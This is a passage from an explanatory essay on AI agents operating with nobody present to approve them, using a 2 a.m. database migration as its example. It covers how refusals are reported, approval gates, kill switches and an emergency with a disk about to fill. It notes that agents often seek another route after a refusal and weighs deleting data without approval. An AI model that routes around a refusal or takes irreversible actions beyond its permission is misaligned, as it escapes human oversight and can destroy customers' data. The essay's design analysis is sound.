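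The administrator would be asleep at 2 a.m. whether or not she favoured deletion, so the software shouldn't report her silence as a refusal. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents often look for another route after a refusal, so an agent told that she had rejected one deletion command might try another. Joshi recommends that every refusal message state that the action did not happen, and either who refused it or that nobody was there.

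Joshi recorded how five agent programs handle unanswered approval requests, and four of them wait indefinitely. Waiting avoids answering on the person's behalf, but it can stall the agent. In the database case, the question can stay open until morning while the agent finishes its other work and shuts down.

Stopping safely takes more steps for an agent than for a train. Suppose the agent turned off the nightly backups while it was copying the records. If it simply stops at 2 a.m., the new database will have no backup of orders that arrive overnight. Before it waits, the agent should turn the backups on again and leave a note of what it has finished.

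An automatic cutoff could make this impossible. If the database agent were a sub-agent in Deochake's scheme, a network fault at 1:30 a.m. might remove its access while it was still switching the website over, leaving it unable to log in to finish or reverse the switch. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) acknowledges a similar drawback in its own design, where failures of the control system lead to refusals. Deochake's parent agent can use a special heartbeat to start an orderly shutdown of sub-agents, but only if the network is working. Designers could also give the agent a second, longer-lasting permission that only lets it restore the backups and return the website to its previous state.

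*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that kill switches and rollbacks may not work for agents that take irreversible actions. The database plan sensibly leaves the deletion until last, so the agent can stop at any earlier point without having destroyed anything.

### When waiting causes the harm

Now suppose the old copy is on the same disk as the new database. The disk has 120 gigabytes free and is filling at one gigabyte a minute. It will be full at 4 a.m., and the website will stop taking orders until the staff arrive at 8.

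A rule that blocks the deletion until somebody approves it would still work as designed. In simulated tests of controls for robots, *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) found that an approval gate blocked every high-risk request that nobody had approved. This shows that the gate works, but a test that counts every blocked request as a success can't reveal cases where blocking does harm.

The administrator's silence still doesn't give the agent permission to delete the old copy. But the agent now has a good reason to wake the on-call engineer, and it should call him at 2:00 instead of waiting for a timeout. It should also look for a less drastic way to free the space. OpenAI advises its models to back things up before irreversible steps, and gives the example of an assistant that offers to archive old emails instead of deleting them. The database agent could copy the old database to another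 storage system, check the copy, and only then remove the original.

If the old database takes up 600 gigabytes and the agent can copy 100 megabytes a second, this will take 100 minutes.

| Copying starts | Copying ends | Time left before the disk is full |
|---|---|---|
| 2:00 | 3:40 | 20 minutes |
| 2:20 | 4:00 | None |
| 2:30 | 4:10 | Ten minutes too late |

A half-hour timeout would therefore be too long, because it would use up the time the agent needs for the safer option. The agent should start copying at 2:00 and keep trying to reach someone as it copies. If the engineer answers at 2:15 and wants the old database left alone, the agent can stop copying and discard the archive.

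The agent would still need permission to store customer data elsewhere and to remove the original after checking the copy. The administrator could have given both permissions at 5 p.m., for use only if the disk was about to fill up. She would also have needed to name the storage system, because an agent that chooses where to put four million customers' details could cause a worse problem than a full disk.

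If there is no other storage and nobody answers, the agent has to choose between a four-hour outage and deleting the old copy. For an ordinary shop, the outage is probably better, because the company can recover from it, while deletion might permanently destroy the correct versions of 1,100 records. The agent could limit the damage by closing the website shortly before 4:00, so that the database doesn't fail in the middle of someone's order.

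In a hospital, a four-hour outage that kept doctors from seeing patients' allergies might be more dangerous than losing the old copy. But the 1,100 mismatched records might also contain allergies, so deleting the old copy could be dangerous too. Somebody who knows the hospital should decide in advance which risk to take, and make sure that a person with the authority to change that decision is awake during the move.
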